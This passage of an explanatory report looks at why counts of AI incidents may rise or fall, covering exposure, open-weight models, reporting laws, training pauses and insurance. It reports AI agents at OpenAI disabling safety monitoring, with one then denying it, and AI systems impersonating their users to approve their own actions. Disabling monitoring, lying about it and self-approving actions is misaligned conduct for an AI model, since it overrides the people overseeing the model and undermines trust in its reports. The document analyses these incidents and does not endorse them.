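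The share of cases in which AI reportedly carried out attack work itself has also risen, from none of the 27 cases from 2024 to 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. This suggests that attackers are giving AI a larger role, though it could also mean that investigators have started to look for it. The site rates 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed, and only 57 have sources from two or more independent publishers. It warns that its counts include only incidents that someone noticed and wrote up.

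### Fewer failures per use, but far more use

AI systems can become safer and still do more total harm if their use grows fast enough, as apparently happened with chatbots between 2024 and 2025. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told the Independent in 2025 that AI is getting safer for its users each year, but that it is also entering new areas and criminals are finding new ways to misuse it. He compared this to the early years of aviation, if everybody had already owned a plane (Cuthbertson (2025), in *It’s going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety to be taken seriously*).

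In this invented example, companies run AI agents 10 million times this year and 100 million times a few years from now, while the failure rate halves. The other figures show how reports and severe harm could change over the same period.

| | This year | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 100 million |
| Runs that cause harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 5,000 |
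| Events that reach a database | 2% (20) | 1% (50) |
| Severe events | 1% (10) | 0.1% (5) |

Harmful events rise fivefold and reports rise 2.5-fold, but severe events fall by half. Developers would have to cut the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 to keep harmful events at 1,000.

It is uncertain whether use will grow tenfold. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites US Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is growth of about 35% a year, slower than the growth in recorded incidents. It also can't continue for long, because even if every firm adopted AI, there would be only about 4.5 times as many firms using it as now.

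Most of any tenfold increase would therefore have to come from firms that already use AI. These firms appear to be using it more heavily. Businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of runs, since a company can spend more by switching to a more expensive model, or run more agents for the same money when prices fall.

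The exposure argument fails if safety improves faster than use grows. Airlines carry roughly ten times as many passengers as in the early 1970s, yet far fewer people die in crashes each year. Self-driving cars may be following the same pattern. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) cites them as a technology that is becoming safer per mile as companies deploy it more widely.

Aviation's improvement took decades, though, and depended on investigators who could examine every crash. Most AI also lacks a measure of use as good as miles driven. To estimate exposure to deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to count the stars that users had given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. People often star a program to find it again later, so stars don't show how much it is used, and the method leaves out commercial tools. Without a better measure, it will be hard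 to tell whether a rise in deepfake fraud comes from wider use or from more dangerous tools.

### How much time restricted access buys

When a company restricts a dangerous model, others usually release something similar within months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks.

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If the institute's estimate of the lag applies to this model, open-weight models should have reached a similar level between August and November 2026. Closed models would have improved further by then. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete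 at about four months, so that length would double once or twice during the lag.

A few months' lead over open-weight models can still be valuable if defenders use it well. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and companies can fix 150 a month. They will have fixed them all within seven months. If an equally capable open-weight model is released after only four, 400 flaws will remain for its users to find.

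Such a model might not cause a surge in attacks. No surge followed the release of Llama 3.1, although that model was far less capable than Mythos Preview. The institute's estimate also covers only performance on test tasks, while a real attacker still has to choose a victim, avoid detection and make money.

Open-weight models could also increase the number of attacks while reducing the number that investigators can confirm. Anthropic was able to detect suspected Chinese state hackers using Claude because they were using its servers. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen them. *AI Hacking Incidents* relies partly on AI companies' records to confirm cases, so a switch to open-weight models could make its best evidence scarcer.

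### What the new laws require

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could raise the official count even if harm stays the same. In November 2025, Wei and Heim found such laws for general-purpose AI in only four places: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since completed its own law.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
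| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Companies that provide AI for uses such as hiring, education and medical devices | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The European dates reflect a delay that took effect in July 2026, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

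California's threshold is high. Its law applies to "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
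- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the last condition. The agents that disabled safety monitoring at OpenAI in October come closer to meeting it, because they did so during ordinary work and one of them then denied it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law follows California's closely, so it may also leave out most incidents in public databases.

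The European definition is much broader and close to the OECD's definition of a serious incident. It includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so hiring software unlawfully rejecting one applicant could qualify. The European rules for high-risk systems could therefore produce far more reports than California's law once they start to apply.

Suppose 100 reportable events happen every year, and journalists discover ten of them. If a new law leads companies to report 60, the known total rises sixfold without any extra harm. The law could also lead companies to find more events. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only by searching its test records, and a company with a legal duty to report has more reason to search.

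The public may not see these reports, though. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The EU's authorities also have to protect confidential information. The new laws are therefore likely to produce official totals that nobody can match to entries in a public database. California's first summary will have no earlier total to compare with, so readers could easily mistake its figures for a sudden rise in incidents.

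Reporting is more open for self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions to the state's motor vehicle department, which gives researchers a benchmark for records based on media reports. One such record, the AI Incident Database, had only 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. The average report arrived 170 days late, and 57% of the months had no incidents. Even with the official data, Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models couldn't identify the state of the risk by themselves and that experts had to interpret them.

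Legal duties could also make companies more secretive. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine industries and found that few try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots avoids the problem because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. McGregor argues that AI companies need to catalogue their failures to improve their products, but that the catalogue can help people sue them.

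Researchers at the Loss of Control Observatory want governments to require AI companies to monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents, and want emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026). The reporting requirement would probably raise the number of recorded incidents much more than California's law, because it wouldn't require a death or a billion dollars in damage.

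### What could hold the numbers down

Better safeguards could reduce the number of harmful events. In tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, OpenAI reduced attacks a hundredfold. If the safeguards worked as well in practice, that reduction would outweigh even a tenfold increase in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that successive models have become more accurate and better aligned with users' wishes, but that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. Companies may therefore give agents harder jobs before the agents are ready.

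Human approval is a weak safeguard if an AI agent can supply the approval itself, and adding more approval steps won't help much. The Observatory has reports of AI systems posing as their users, imitating the users' writing and approving their own actions.

AI companies also slowed down for a time in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*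 (2026).

These pauses probably reduced the risk of another break-in during a test, but they can't do much to reduce incidents overall. Most recorded incidents involve products that people already use. Scammers, for example, can clone voices with released models. The pauses were also short relative to the pace of progress. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, two weeks is an eighth of the doubling time. The agents that disabled safety monitoring at OpenAI did so in October, after the company announced its September pause.

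AI can help defenders limit the damage from a cyberattack. Allianz Commercial's claims analysis found much lower costs from data breaches and business interruptions at organisations that use AI to prevent and detect attacks, according to IT-Online. A ransomware attack that steals and encrypts data can cost 1,000 times as much as one stopped early. Some of the difference between organisations may come from their budgets, since a company that buys the latest detection software probably also has better staff and backups. If AI does help, it should reduce severe harm more than the number of recorded incidents, because an attack stopped early may still be recorded as an incident.

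Reports could also level off because journalists lose interest. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty as one of the features that make an incident more likely to reach a database, so the thousandth voice-cloning scam is less likely to be recorded than the first. That would limit reports of fraud even if fraud kept growing.

Interest in AI incidents can also generate more interest. In 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian cited a study in a headline about deepfake fraud on an "industrial scale". A headline like this may lead to more articles about deepfakes and then more entries in the database. New kinds of incident, such as break-ins by AI agents, are also still surprising enough to make the news.

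A shortage of editors may limit the database's count before a shortage of news stories does. McGregor's slides list one person, Daniel Atherton, as the editing team. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget, rising hosting costs and a search for sponsors. The upper end of the hackathon forecast, about 4,000 incidents a year, would require 11 new entries a day, six times the rate in autumn 2026. If the editors can't keep up, the count will stop rising even though incidents are still increasing.

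The kind of automation the OECD's monitor uses could remove this limit. But if the AI Incident Database started using AI to find incidents, the new method alone could double its count within months. Anyone comparing years would then have to recount the earlier years with the same method.

### What insurers expect

Insurers have money at stake if harm rises, so their expectations deserve more weight than a vague warning. Allianz Commercial thinks a sharp rise in claims is likely as more companies adopt AI, although AI isn't yet among the top 20 causes of loss. Michael Daum, who leads its work on AI claims, expects losses to lag behind the risks that cause them and says "a future wave of AI claims is starting to build", according to IT-Online. The company doesn't estimate when claims will rise or by how much.

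*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. An exclusion is better evidence of what an insurer believes than a press release, because the insurer can lose customers over it. But it doesn't show that the insurer expects large losses. Insurers also avoid risks they can't estimate, and AI changes too quickly for them to set prices from past claims, as they usually do.

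The number of claims will also depend on what insurers cover. Claims could fall if many insurers exclude AI and leave victims to bear the losses themselves, but they will rise if insurers start to sell policies made for AI agents, because more victims will have cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that such policies could offer companies billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if insurers work together. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in that outcome.

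The number of AI claims will also depend on what insurers count as one. Allianz Commercial proposes four categories: losses that AI causes directly, shareholder suits over exaggerated statements about AI, crimes that AI makes easier, and business interruptions that last longer because a company relies on AI and has no fallback. Under the last category, a flood could produce an AI loss if the company couldn't work without its AI system. Insurers that adopt these categories will find more AI losses among the claims they already receive.

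Very large losses are possible because many companies depend on the same suppliers. Three companies' models account for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so a fault in one could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. A public database might record that as one incident. The paper describes a worst case in which a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage costs the economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. It gives no probability or date for this scenario.

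Most dated forecasts of severe harm concern extreme events, such as the estimates by Saeri and colleagues for catastrophes by late 2030. There is no widely cited forecast, from Metaculus or any similar platform, of how many people AI will kill or how much money it will cost in a given year. A forecasting platform could ask whether insurers will confirm more than $1 billion in losses caused directly by AI in 2028, which would be roughly ten times what Allianz Commercial thinks the cases it is tracking now could cost. The question would need a fixed definition of an AI loss, because otherwise a change in how insurers label claims could decide the answer.
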